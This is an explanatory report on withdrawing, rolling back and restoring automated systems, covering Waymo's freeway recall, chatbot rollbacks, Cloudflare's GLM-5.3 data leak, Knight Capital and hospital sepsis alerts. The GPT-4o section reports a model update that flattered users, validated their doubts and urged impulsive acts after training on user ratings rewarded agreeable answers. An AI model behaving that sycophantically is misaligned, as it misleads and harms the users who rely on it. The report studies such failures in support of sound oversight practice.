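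The tests should also include the hazards that the old priorities were meant to avoid. If a car now gives a row of cones priority over a lorry drifting into its lane, the engineers have replaced one danger with another. A car that slows whenever it suspects construction may brake for a few stray cones in fast traffic. Waymo's report describes what the company changed but not how it tested the changes.

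### How many clean encounters are enough?

Replays and test tracks can't settle how often the repaired cars will fail on real roads. For that the operator has to count. Suppose the cars meet $n$ closures and enter none of them. If the true failure rate is $r$ and the encounters are independent, the chance of such a clean run is $(1-r)^n$. The highest rate that is still credible at the 95% confidence level is the one that makes this chance 5%:

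$$(1-r)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is called the rule of three because $-\ln 0.05$ is 2.996. The last column below uses the thresholds section's hypothetical fleet, which encounters 400 construction zones a day.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean encounters needed | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | Less than a day |
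| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 7.5 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 75 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | About 2 years |

The same arithmetic limits what Waymo can infer from its lack of collisions. With 11 entries into closed lanes and no collision, the chance that an entry ends in one could still be as high as 24%. (With so few cases the shortcut gives 27%, so the exact formula is better.)

A trial can still count after one failure, but it has to be longer. The 3 in the rule becomes 4.7 after one failure and 6.3 after two. To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 after one failure, the fleet needs about 4,700 encounters instead of 3,000. The operator should choose the length beforehand, because planning on 3,000 encounters and extending the trial only if a car fails lowers the confidence from 95% to about 92%.

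The rule also often rejects systems that meet the required rate. Suppose the operator requires 3,000 encounters without a failure, and the repaired cars' true failure rate is 1 in 3,000. That is a third of the allowed rate of 1 in 1,000, but the cars have only a 37% chance of passing. For a 90% chance, their true rate would have to be about 1 in 30,000.

What the company knows about the repair also matters when the failure is a simple bug. If the cause is clear and the new software removes it, there is good reason to expect a low failure rate before any car returns. This reasoning is weaker for Waymo's closures, because the cars failed again after the company's corrections in both April and June.

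The rule's bigger weakness is that it assumes encounters are independent, which makes it too lenient. The 13 entries in spring happened on three days, with five on 19 April and seven on 18 May. Cars running the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same closure. If 20 cars pass each closure, the fleet's 400 daily encounters cover only 20 different sites, and collecting 3,000 different sites would take 150 days instead of 7.5. An operator should count both closures and encounters, because the effective number of independent tests will be somewhere between the two totals.

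### Returning in stages

A staged return limits the harm a bad fix can do while there is still little evidence that it works. An operator of driverless cars might begin with a safety driver behind the wheel, then run empty cars, then carry passengers in one city. California already requires similar stages for new companies. A company must test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to deploy commercially, and each phase takes at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles, Reuters reported in April (Mishra, 2026).

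That mileage is weak evidence about rare conditions. If a car drove all 50,000 miles without any failure, the rule of three would rule out more than one failure per 16,700 miles. But if it met a closed freeway lane only once every 500 miles, it would have met just 100 closures, and its failure rate at closures could still be as high as 3%. An operator returning after a known failure should therefore set its stages by how many times the cars meet the condition that caused the failure, and send its test cars where road crews are working.

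Waymo returned in stages in July, but it spent only five days in Phoenix before expanding to the other cities. If its cars there met 50 closures a day, five days without a failure would rule out only failure rates above 1.2%. The ramp failures had happened in Phoenix, but the cars had crossed lines of cones in the Bay Area. The earlier driving from 25 June may have given Waymo a larger and more relevant sample, but it hasn't published one.

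Waymo can collect evidence now through supervised testing. A spokesperson told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that the company was continuing freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel. A good specialist will take over before the car reaches the cones, so the company has to work out, usually by simulation, whether the car would have stayed out by itself. If it counts every such takeover as a success, it will measure the specialists' skill instead of the car's.

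California will lift its order when Waymo shows that it has taken "effective corrective actions". Potter reports that the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has given no timetable and no figure for "reliably". Without a figure, it can weigh the evidence as a whole, but Waymo does not know how much to collect, and outsiders will find it hard to assess the eventual decision. A published standard, such as a maximum failure rate over a minimum number of different closures, would help both Waymo and outsiders.

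According to Hale, as of 28 November the federal filing contained no final fix for the closed-lane problem and the cars were staying off freeways. By 5 December, no report had appeared of the cars returning to freeways.

### When to stop again

A clean trial doesn't show that the problem has gone, so the operator has to keep watching for long enough to catch what the trial could have missed. If the cars still fail at 1 in 10,000 closures, the hypothetical fleet has a 76% chance of getting through its first week without an entry. It needs about 75 days of close monitoring before the absence of entries is good evidence that the problem is fixed. Waymo's problem took nearly that long to reappear in the record, with the first entries that Wilkins describes coming about nine weeks after passengers returned to the freeways.

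A change to the fleet can also make earlier evidence obsolete. The June recall covered only Waymo's fifth-generation driving system, but the autumn incidents involved the sixth generation as well. A good record for one doesn't necessarily apply to the other, even if both run much of the same software.

Before returning the cars to service, the operator should decide what would make it withdraw them again. Suppose the repaired cars enter 1 in 30,000 closures, a rate the operator accepts, but could relapse to 1 in 1,000. The simplest rule is to stop the fleet at the first entry. In the hypothetical fleet, this detects a relapse in about two and a half days on average, but it also stops the fleet about every 75 days when there has been no relapse. Waiting for two entries within 15 days reduces these unnecessary stops to about one every 16 months, but a relapse then takes about five days to detect,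 and one more car enters a work zone in that time.

People on foot work in those lanes, which favours the stricter rule. A needless stop also causes fairly little disruption, because passengers can still travel on city streets. The operator could reduce the disruption further by stopping freeway trips in only one city after the first entry and in every city after the second.

Waymo's recall report contains no such rule. In May the company restricted its cars the day after seven of them entered work lanes. In the autumn its freeway rides continued through at least eight incidents and ended on the day the state intervened. If Waymo had been required to stop at the first entry, it would have taken its cars off the affected city's freeways up to six weeks earlier.

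## How are AI models rolled back or switched off in software?

A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can withdraw a model by sending users' requests to a different one. This can take seconds if everything is ready, but OpenAI needed about 24 hours to return ChatGPT to an earlier version of its GPT-4o model in April 2025.

Unlike a robotaxi stopped by a flood, a chatbot often gets worse because the company has changed something, such as the model, its instructions or the machines it runs on. Preparing to withdraw a chatbot therefore starts with how the company releases changes.

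### Releasing a change to a few users first

In a staged release, also known as a canary release, the company gives the new version to a small share of users, perhaps 1%, and keeps the rest on the old one. A setting called a feature flag controls the share. The software might turn each account name into a number from 0 to 99 that looks random but never changes. With the flag at 1%, accounts numbered 0 get the new version. Raising the flag to 10% adds accounts numbered 1 to 9, and setting it to zero returns everyone to the old version without anyone having to install anything.

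The company compares the two groups over the same hours, so that a busy evening affects both equally. Suppose users give a thumbs-down to a share $p_0$ of the old version's answers and $p_1$ of the new version's. The number of answers the company needs from each version is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{10.5\,[\,p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)\,]}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate needs about 28,000 answers to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 2.4%. If the 1% group gets 100,000 answers a day, collecting them takes about seven hours. Detecting a rise from 2% to 2.04% with the same test takes about 2.6 million answers, or 26 days. Both estimates are optimistic because they assume that answers are independent, but one annoyed user may press the button many times.

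An automatic stop rule sets the flag to zero without waiting for a person. It might act if the new version returns twice as many error messages as the old one over ten minutes. The threshold for stopping should be low, because a false alarm only returns 1% of users to the version they had the day before.

If the new version does well, the company widens the release, for example to 10%, 50% and then 100%, and waits at each stage. Engineers call the wait a soak period. It gives slow faults time to appear, but neither the wait nor the stop rule helps with a fault the company isn't measuring.

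### What has to be ready beforehand

Setting the flag to zero works only while the old model is still loaded on enough servers. This is the case early in a release, when the old model still serves 99% of users. Once the release is complete, the old model may exist only as a stored file, because large models fill the memory of expensive chips and a company may not have enough chips to run two models at full scale. The servers then have to reload the old model in batches.

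How long a rollback takes depends partly on how many servers can be offline at once. Suppose a company runs the new version on 1,000 servers and needs 900 of them at the evening peak, which leaves 100 to switch at a time. If each batch takes 30 minutes to finish its current conversations, load the old model and pass a check, the rollback takes five hours. At night, when 600 servers are enough, the company can switch 400 at a time and finish in an hour and a half.

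A chatbot's behaviour depends on its model, default settings, serving software and system prompt (the standing instructions that the company places before each conversation), so the stored version should include all of them. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that the company tunes Claude Code, its programming assistant, before each model release because every model behaves slightly differently. An operator that restores an old model but keeps the new prompt may be running a combination nobody has tested.

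The old version must also be able to read whatever the new one has saved. If an update changes how a chatbot stores facts about its users, a rollback could lose those facts. Document search systems have a similar problem. They use a model to turn each document into a list of numbers, and lists from different models usually can't be compared. A company that deleted the old lists would have to rebuild them before rolling back.

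Engineers should test the switch before an emergency by rolling back a healthy release on a quiet day. The test shows whether the stored copy loads, whether the old prompt comes with it and how long the rollback takes.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as endorsing harmful and delusional statements.

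The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which the model learns to give answers that score highly. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before release, OpenAI ran its standard evaluations and gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions on separate groups. The evaluations generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the new version. Some of the company's expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no release test for it. It launched the update because of the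 users' response and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was a poor check for flattery because one of its measures was thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of signal OpenAI had just added to training. If people reward flattery, training on their ratings produces more of it, and testing on their ratings makes that look like an improvement. A larger test would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer, and an automatic stop rule based on those ratings wouldn't have been triggered. The testers' unease was vaguer evidence, but it didn't share this bias.

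OpenAI spent the two days after the rollout watching user feedback and internal signals. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, and on Monday 28 April it began a full rollback to the previous version. OpenAI staged the rollback, as it had the release. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* quotes a Tuesday post by Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that the rollback was complete for free users and that paying users would follow.

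OpenAI says the rollback took around 24 hours so that it could keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. That is a reasonable concern for a service with 500 million users, according to Neowin's figure. But because the rollback was slow, finishing the rollout in about a day left more people using the update while it was being withdrawn. If OpenAI had held the update at 5% of users over the weekend, up to 25 million people would have had it by Sunday instead of nearly everyone, and the rest would still have been using the old model. The delay would have helped only if someone had used it to read users' complaints, since the ratings looked fine.

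OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when testers' judgement is the only evidence and the A/B results look good. In some cases it will first offer a new version to volunteers, who can explain what is wrong in more detail than a thumbs-up rating allows.

### A prompt patch or a rollback

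OpenAI could change the system prompt on Sunday night because the prompt is only text. Once the servers have the new wording, they can add it to the next conversation without loading another model, and OpenAI can undo the change just as easily.

A prompt patch is weaker than a rollback because it leaves the trained model in place. Training had changed the model's weights in a way that made agreeable answers more likely, and an instruction not to flatter people counteracts that tendency without removing it. The model also responds to everything the user writes, so the instruction may have less effect in a long conversation with someone who keeps asking for reassurance. OpenAI expected the patch to reduce much of the harm but still went ahead with the rollback.

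The patch is also a new change, with side effects of its own. In April 2026, Anthropic told Claude Code to keep the text between its actions to 25 words and its final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more detail. The company had tested the instruction for several weeks and found no loss of quality. After release, one evaluation in a broader set showed a 3% drop for two models. Engineers should expect that a patch written in a hurry can also have harmful effects that testing missed.

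By contrast, the previous version of GPT-4o had already been in public use, so OpenAI knew its faults fairly well. But rolling back also meant that users lost whatever the update had improved, such as its fresher information. It made sense to patch first and then roll back, because the patch reduced the harm while the slower, more reliable rollback was under way.

### Faults outside the model

Rolling back to an older model does not help if the fault lies outside the model. Anthropic traced two periods of complaints about its Claude models, in 2025 and 2026, to the software and settings around them. The 2025 dates come from the company's status page, as quoted in *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025), and the 2026 dates come from Anthropic's account of the Claude Code faults.

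| Fault | Introduced | How Anthropic found it | Fixed or reverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug that degraded some Claude Sonnet 4 answers | 5 August 2025 | User reports | 4 September |
| Separate bug in some Claude Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 answers | 26 August 2025 | User reports | 5 September |
| Lower default reasoning effort in Claude Code | 4 March 2026 | User feedback soon after release | 7 April |
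| Bug that discarded Claude Code's earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | User reports, then over a week to confirm the cause | 10 April |
| Prompt instruction to write less | 16 April 2026 | Removing prompt lines one by one and testing again | 20 April |

The 2025 faults were in the infrastructure that runs the models. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributes them solely to three bugs and says Anthropic never lowers quality because of demand. The first bug became worse from 29 August, more than three weeks after it began. Anthropic had also reported an earlier fault that affected its Opus models for 56.5 hours.

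The dates of the fixes should also be read with care. According to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the company added a week after the second bug's listed end that the bug had also affected Claude Opus 3. The same day, Anthropic said it had identified the root causes and taken measures against each. It closed the incident on 17 September.

These faults were hard to recognise because the service kept running. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that they first looked like normal variation in performance. It also notes that running one service on three kinds of hardware is difficult. A staged release on one kind of chip gives little evidence of how the service will perform on another, so each kind needs its own small first stage.

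Anthropic had much the same trouble in 2026. It started investigating complaints in early March but at first couldn't distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. The changes had reached different groups of users on different dates. From 26 March to 7 April, the lower effort setting and the reasoning bug were both in effect, so a user who complained that Claude Code had become less intelligent might have had either problem or both.

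The first of these was deliberate. Anthropic had reduced the default effort, which controls how long the model reasons, because some users were waiting so long that the program seemed frozen. It told users about the change and made the setting easier to find, but most kept the new default. A setting that users can change is therefore a weak substitute for a rollback. Anthropic eventually restored the higher default because users preferred better answers to shorter waits.

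The second was a bug in a measure to save computing. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the program was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, but it cleared the reasoning at every later turn as well. Claude kept working but gradually lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices, which made it forgetful and repetitive. A tester who opened a fresh session and worked without a long break would not have triggered the bug.

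The bug got through human and automated code reviews, automated tests and use by staff. Two unrelated experiments then made it harder for Anthropic to reproduce. One of them, a change in how the program displayed reasoning, hid the bug in most sessions. Customers who used the same models through Anthropic's programming interface were unaffected, so the fault had to be in the products built on top of the models.

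Separate feature flags could have narrowed the search further. If Anthropic had turned off the reasoning change for a random half of the sessions that had been idle for an hour, and complaints had fallen in that half, it would have found the cause without reproducing the bug. This works only if each change has its own flag and the company looks at the affected sessions separately, because a fault limited to those sessions can disappear in an average over all users.

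Anthropic has promised soak periods, gradual rollouts and broader evaluations for any change that could make Claude less capable. It has also said it will test every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model and have more of its staff use the exact public version. These measures are sensible, but the reasoning bug shows that a soak period must include the kind of use that triggers a fault, as well as last long enough.

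### Cloudflare's suspension of GLM-5.3

Sometimes there is no good earlier version to restore. Cloudflare launched the model GLM-5.3 on Workers AI, its service for renting access to AI models, on 27 August 2026. In the next two weeks, 155 of the model's answers contained data from other customers' requests. This happened because a mismatch in Cloudflare's configuration triggered a bug in SGLang, an open-source program for running models, according to Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026).

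Cloudflare had configured the model to accept prompts of up to 1,048,576 tokens (words or parts of words), but the memory in which it first processed a prompt could hold only 681,280. One group of machines read each prompt and another wrote the reply. According to *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus* (Cornelißen, 2026), when a prompt was too long for the memory, SGLang rejected it and replaced it with a one-token placeholder, but the request continued. The first group then filled one page of memory, and the second read all the pages set aside for the request, including some that still held other customers' text. The customer received a fluent answer and no error message.

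Cloudflare knew about the mismatch before launch but assumed SGLang would reject long prompts. Cloudflare's tests checked speed and whether requests succeeded, not the content of the answers. An automatic stop rule based on error rates would also have failed, because the leaking requests counted as successes.

A small first stage would probably have missed the leak too. The 155 answers average about 12 a day. If Cloudflare had released the model to a random 1% of requests for one day, and leaks had been equally common throughout, there would have been an 89% chance of no leaks. Testing one prompt of 700,000 tokens before launch could have revealed the bug, if someone had read the answer.

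Gadi Evron, a security researcher at Knostic, reported the leak late on 8 September. Digital Matters' *Cloudflare Workers AI Leak* (2026) gives the times from Cloudflare's account. On 9 September, Cloudflare declared an incident, reproduced the leak within 25 minutes and made the model, GLM-5.3, private at 14:00 UTC, at least 14 hours after Evron's report. It then corrected the configuration, installed a patched version of SGLang and restored customers' access at 19:40, 5 hours and 40 minutes after removing it.

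The faulty setting had been there since launch, so Cloudflare had to repair the deployment instead of rolling it back. With customers' data at risk, shutting the model down while engineers checked it was better than keeping it running and refusing any prompt above 681,280 tokens. That scope restriction would have left most customers unaffected, but it would have been safe only if the engineers were already sure that shorter prompts didn't leak.

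Cloudflare could also have launched GLM-5.3 with a lower token limit, as it had done with the previous model, GLM-5.2, in June. Cloudflare's *Introducing GLM-5.2 on Workers AI* (2026) announced a limit of 262,144 tokens, a quarter of what that model could handle, with plans to raise it later. The same limit on GLM-5.3 would have kept every prompt well within the available memory.

Cloudflare controlled only its own copy of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model. Anyone else running models on SGLang with the same arrangement of separate machines had to install the fix themselves. Cornelißen notes that a user had reported the SGLang bug on 6 July, seven weeks before Cloudflare's launch, but had described it as a cause of nonsense output. Nobody had publicly recognised it as a leak.

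During the shutdown, customers learned little about why the model was gone. The public notice, preserved in IsDown's *Cloudflare Workers AI increased errors* (2026), described the problem as an increase in errors. That might lead a customer to try again later, but not to check whether recent answers contained a stranger's data. Cloudflare published its full account on 26 October, a week after SGLang released a version with the recommended fixes. Waiting may have protected others who ran the same software, but that is a much weaker reason for not warning the customers whose data had leaked. Cloudflare's account doesn't mention whether the company contacted them.

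### When going back makes things worse

Rolling back can spread a fault if the older version is the dangerous one. This happened on 1 August 2012 at Knight Capital, a US stockbroker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. Its automated order router was not an AI model, but it used the same tools of staged release, flags and rollback. The facts come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a US Securities and Exchange Commission settlement order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

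The router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 engineers moved the code that stopped Power Peg once it had filled the customer's order, and they never tested the function again. In 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once activated the old function.

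From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked. Installing the code in stages didn't reveal the mistake, because new code gets very little testing until real requests reach it, and the trading programme that used the flag didn't start until 1 August.

When the market opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders that Knight had already filled. Knight's engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven good servers. The flag was still on and the old function was still there, so those servers also began sending orders that had already been filled.

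In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades and lost over $460 million. Turning off the flag would probably have stopped the trades, and disconnecting the router from the market certainly would have, but Knight had no guidance for staff on when to disconnect a faulty system. Its engineers looked for the cause while the router kept trading. When a fault is that expensive, it is better to stop the system before diagnosing it.

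An automatic limit would have stopped the trading faster than any engineer could. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but nothing enforced it. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, which would have passed the limit in less than a second if they had built up steadily in that account. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies.

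Before the market opened, Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

The same danger applies to an AI service. An older model may be vulnerable to a trick that no longer works on the newer one, or it may respond badly to a setting whose meaning engineers have since changed. Before rolling back, the operator should check what inputs the old version will now receive, including flags, prompts and data. If there isn't time to check, switching the function off is safer than restoring a version that may no longer work with the rest of the system.

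### Taking away a model people rely on

Removing a model can also hurt its users even when the replacement works as intended. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users objected. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, and others treated it as a companion. OpenAI restored access for paying subscribers within days.

OpenAI had reason to expect this. In its account of the April rollback, the company wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. To such a user, a new model can feel like a stranger with access to the same conversations. Withdrawing a model can cause real distress, and an operator should account for it when setting a threshold for withdrawal.

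But users' attachment isn't evidence that a model is safe. In April, OpenAI withdrew a version a few days after its full release, although people in the company's A/B test had liked it. Some of the users who most want to keep an overly agreeable model may be the ones it is harming. That is a reason to help them through the change, with notice and a way to export their conversations, rather than to keep the model indefinitely.

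Businesses may have software that depends on how a particular model responds. Cloudflare gives them notice when it retires a model for ordinary reasons. It postponed the retirement of Kimi K2.5 from 10 to 30 May and warned customers that their requests would then go automatically to Kimi K2.6 (*Planned model deprecations on Workers AI*, 2026). This keeps their programs running, but the successor costs more and may respond differently to the same prompts, so customers still need time to test it.

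An urgent withdrawal leaves customers no time to test their prompts on a replacement model. When Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 worldwide in June 2026, customers began to worry about relying on American AI services, and Chinese competitors had an opportunity, according to *Anthropic's AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* (Shen, 2026). A business can protect itself by testing its prompts on a second company's model in advance.

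Operators can reduce the harm of withdrawing a model by giving users as much notice as the danger allows. Cloudflare couldn't give customers three weeks' warning while GLM-5.3 was leaking their data. OpenAI faced no such emergency in August 2025 and could have kept GPT-4o available alongside GPT-5 from the start.

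## How do hospitals withdraw clinical AI when patients or practice change?

A hospital's prediction model can start to fail even if nobody changes it. In spring 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital was using software from Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, to warn staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The fault arose because COVID-19 changed the hospital's mix of patients. Since an update hadn't caused it, rolling back to an earlier version wouldn't have helped, so the hospital turned the alerts off.

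### Michigan's sepsis alert

The Epic Sepsis Model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, meant as the percentage chance of developing sepsis in the next six hours. Michigan's wards set the alert to trigger at a score of 6, according to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. Such a low threshold produces many false alarms. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that the model flagged nearly one in five patients and that only 12% of those had sepsis during their stay, so staff had to check about eight patients to find one case.

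The pandemic weakened the link between fever and bacterial sepsis, as Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A fever could now easily come from the virus. Nurses reported more alerts than they could cope with, and the hospital's committee for clinical AI decided to stop them. The pause came between three and four weeks after the hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient, according to Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. They counted how many alerts the model would generate at a threshold of 6 in Michigan and 23 other hospitals:

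| Days since first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 to 15 days before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 to 6 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 to 13 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 to 20 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 to 27 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 to 41 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

The share of patients with an alert was a better signal than the number of alerts. The share was already rising in the second week, but the number didn't rise in the first two weeks because the hospitals were cancelling operations and emptying their beds. On these averages, a hospital with a warning limit of 12% and a stop limit of 18% would have passed the warning limit in the third week and the stop limit in the fourth, which is when Michigan paused its alerts. An automatic limit would have been about as fast as the nurses' complaints were.

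The rise in alerts doesn't prove that the model became less accurate. Cancelled operations removed many low-risk patients, and if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have set off an alert, the original 953 alerts would have covered 14% of those who remained. The other 410 alerts a day came from patients who were sicker, patients the model misjudged, or both. Wong and colleagues didn't test accuracy, so their counts can't distinguish between these explanations. The letter calls the alerts "spurious" but gives no figures. Karandeep Singh, who headed the Michigan committee, co-wrote both papers.

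The hospital had a good reason to pause the alerts even if they were accurate, because nurses had little time to spare during the first wave of COVID-19. If each check takes ten minutes, nurses on a 100-patient unit whose alerts rise from 9 to 21 a day spend three and a half hours a day on checks instead of an hour and a half.

Restricting the alert's scope might have kept some of its benefit. The hospital could have raised the threshold above 6, but that would have helped only if the patients with the highest scores were still the most likely to have sepsis, which was doubtful once COVID-19 had changed what a fever indicated. It could also have turned off the alert only for patients with COVID-19, provided it had quick and reliable test results.

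The published accounts don't mention a replacement for the alert. Doctors and nurses probably relied on their own judgement, perhaps helped by the simple rules hospitals used before AI. Those rules also count a high temperature as a warning sign, so COVID-19 would have triggered many of them too.

Patients may have lost little from the pause. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later evaluation of the same model on 77,000 adults. The model looked accurate when researchers included predictions made after patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis, but by then doctors already suspected sepsis. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles*, accuracy was 62% on data from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% on data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. Accuracy here means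 how often the model scores a patient who develops sepsis above one who doesn't, so guessing would get 50%. Epic replied that hospitals with different ways of working had found the model improved patients' outcomes.

### Changes a hospital can see coming

Hospitals had little notice of COVID-19, but they know the dates of many other changes in advance, such as replacing a scanner, adopting a more sensitive blood test, switching to new diagnostic codes or taking over a group of rural clinics. Even a routine update to the records system can change the definition of a variable that a model uses. The checklist in the letter by Finlayson and colleagues divides such changes into those in technology, in patients and settings, and in behaviour.

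Changes in practice are easier to miss because people may not realize that they affect a model. When doctors start ordering a set of tests earlier in a patient's stay, the model gets different data for the same kind of patient. Widespread use of statins, which lower cholesterol, made older models of heart risk less accurate. In dermatology, surgeons' ink marks on skin can affect a model that classifies photographs, and some clinics use these marks more than others.

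For a planned change, the hospital can hide the model's output from staff on the day of the change, keep calculating it in the background, and show it again once the results on new data look sound. Staff lose the use of the model for some days or weeks, but the hospital does not have to wait for the model to fail before finding a problem.

### Late and unreliable outcomes

A hospital may wait days to find out whether a patient had sepsis, and months or years to find out that a scan showed an early cancer.

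The recorded outcome can also change when patients' health doesn't. Finlayson and colleagues note that definitions of sepsis vary between hospitals and over time, and that differences in payment have measurably increased how often hospitals record it. If doctors start recording sepsis in milder cases, a model that worked last year will appear to miss more patients this year, and a hospital might withdraw the model because of a change in record-keeping.

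### When an alert changes the outcome it predicts

Treatment creates a harder problem because it can make a successful alert count as a false alarm in the hospital's data. If an alert leads a nurse to call a doctor, and early antibiotics stop the infection from becoming sepsis, the record shows an alert with no sepsis after it.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients will develop sepsis without early treatment. The model flags 200 patients, including 60 of those 100. Early treatment prevents sepsis in two thirds of the patients who would otherwise develop it.

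| | Staff ignore the alerts | Staff act on the alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who develop sepsis | 60 of 200 | 20 of 200 |
| Other patients who develop sepsis | 40 of 800 | 40 of 800 |
| Share of alerts followed by sepsis | 30% | 10% |
| Share of sepsis cases the model flagged | 60% | 33% |
| Total sepsis cases | 100 | 60 |

The model is the same in both columns, but it looks much worse when it prevents 40 cases. A rule to switch it off whenever sepsis followed fewer than 20% of alerts would remove it from the hospital where it helps and keep it in the one where staff ignore it.

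A bad model can produce the same 10%. If it flagged only 20 of the 100 patients and treatment helped none of them, 20 of its 200 alerts would still be followed by sepsis. There would be 100 cases in total instead of 60, but the hospital can interpret that total only if it knows how many patients would have become ill without the alerts, which it won't know during a pandemic.

If the hospital runs the model silently, with alerts hidden from staff, it can measure the error rate without staff responses affecting the results. It can do this during a pause without further harm to patients, as long as the model keeps calculating scores. Sequential tests, which let staff check the results as often as they like, can then show whether the error rate has risen.

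Another method is to hide the alerts for a random tenth of patients while the tool stays in use. In this example, 20 flagged patients have their alerts hidden and 6 of them develop sepsis, which gives the correct estimate of 30%. But with so few patients, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 54%, and four of the six would have avoided sepsis with an alert. A hospital would need a strong reason to do this with a tool it believes works, though it is easier to justify when the benefit is in real doubt.

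### Staff who have come to rely on a tool

Withdrawing a tool doesn't always restore a hospital's earlier performance. The letter's checklist cites software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Radiologists who relied on it too heavily became worse at detecting disease themselves. If the hospital withdraws the software suddenly, patients' mammograms may be read less carefully than before the hospital bought it.

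When clinicians rely on a model, they also take longer to notice its failures. Finlayson and colleagues ask clinicians to report when a model's predictions conflict with their own judgement, but a doctor who has stopped forming a separate judgement won't notice a conflict. The Michigan nurses noticed a problem because there were too many alerts. If alerts had instead stopped appearing for some patients, the problem would have been much harder to notice.

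A hospital can prepare to withdraw a tool by having staff work without it on selected quiet days, as engineers rehearse a rollback. It may also need extra readers or more frequent checks on patients in the first days after a withdrawal. A rise in missed cases during those days doesn't prove that the tool was safe, since the rise may reflect work that staff stopped doing while they used the tool.

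### What device recalls remove

When a medical device is faulty, its manufacturer may recall it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines a recall as a firm's "removal or correction of a marketed product" that the agency considers to break the law (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025, *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*). Manufacturers usually act voluntarily, though the FDA can order a recall in rare cases. Because a recall can be just a correction, a hospital may keep using a recalled device after a software update.

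*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, *JAMA Health Forum*, 2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall records up to November 2024. It found 182 recall events involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). Of those events, 79 (43.4%) happened within 12 months of FDA clearance, about twice the rate for all devices cleared by the same route.

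The 43% is a share of recall events, not of devices, and one device can have several recalls. The study estimates that 96.6% of devices got through their first year without a recall, so about 3.4% were recalled in that time.

Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the 182 events, and delays or loss of function for 44. At the end of the study, 108 recalls were still open, 20 of them after more than three years. An open recall may mean that the manufacturer hasn't finished its correction, but it doesn't show how many hospitals have stopped using the device.

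*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that 43 of 903 devices had been recalled, based on data up to August 2024. The median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days, or about 15 months. The two studies differ in dates and methods, but both suggest that roughly one AI device in twenty had been recalled by late 2024.

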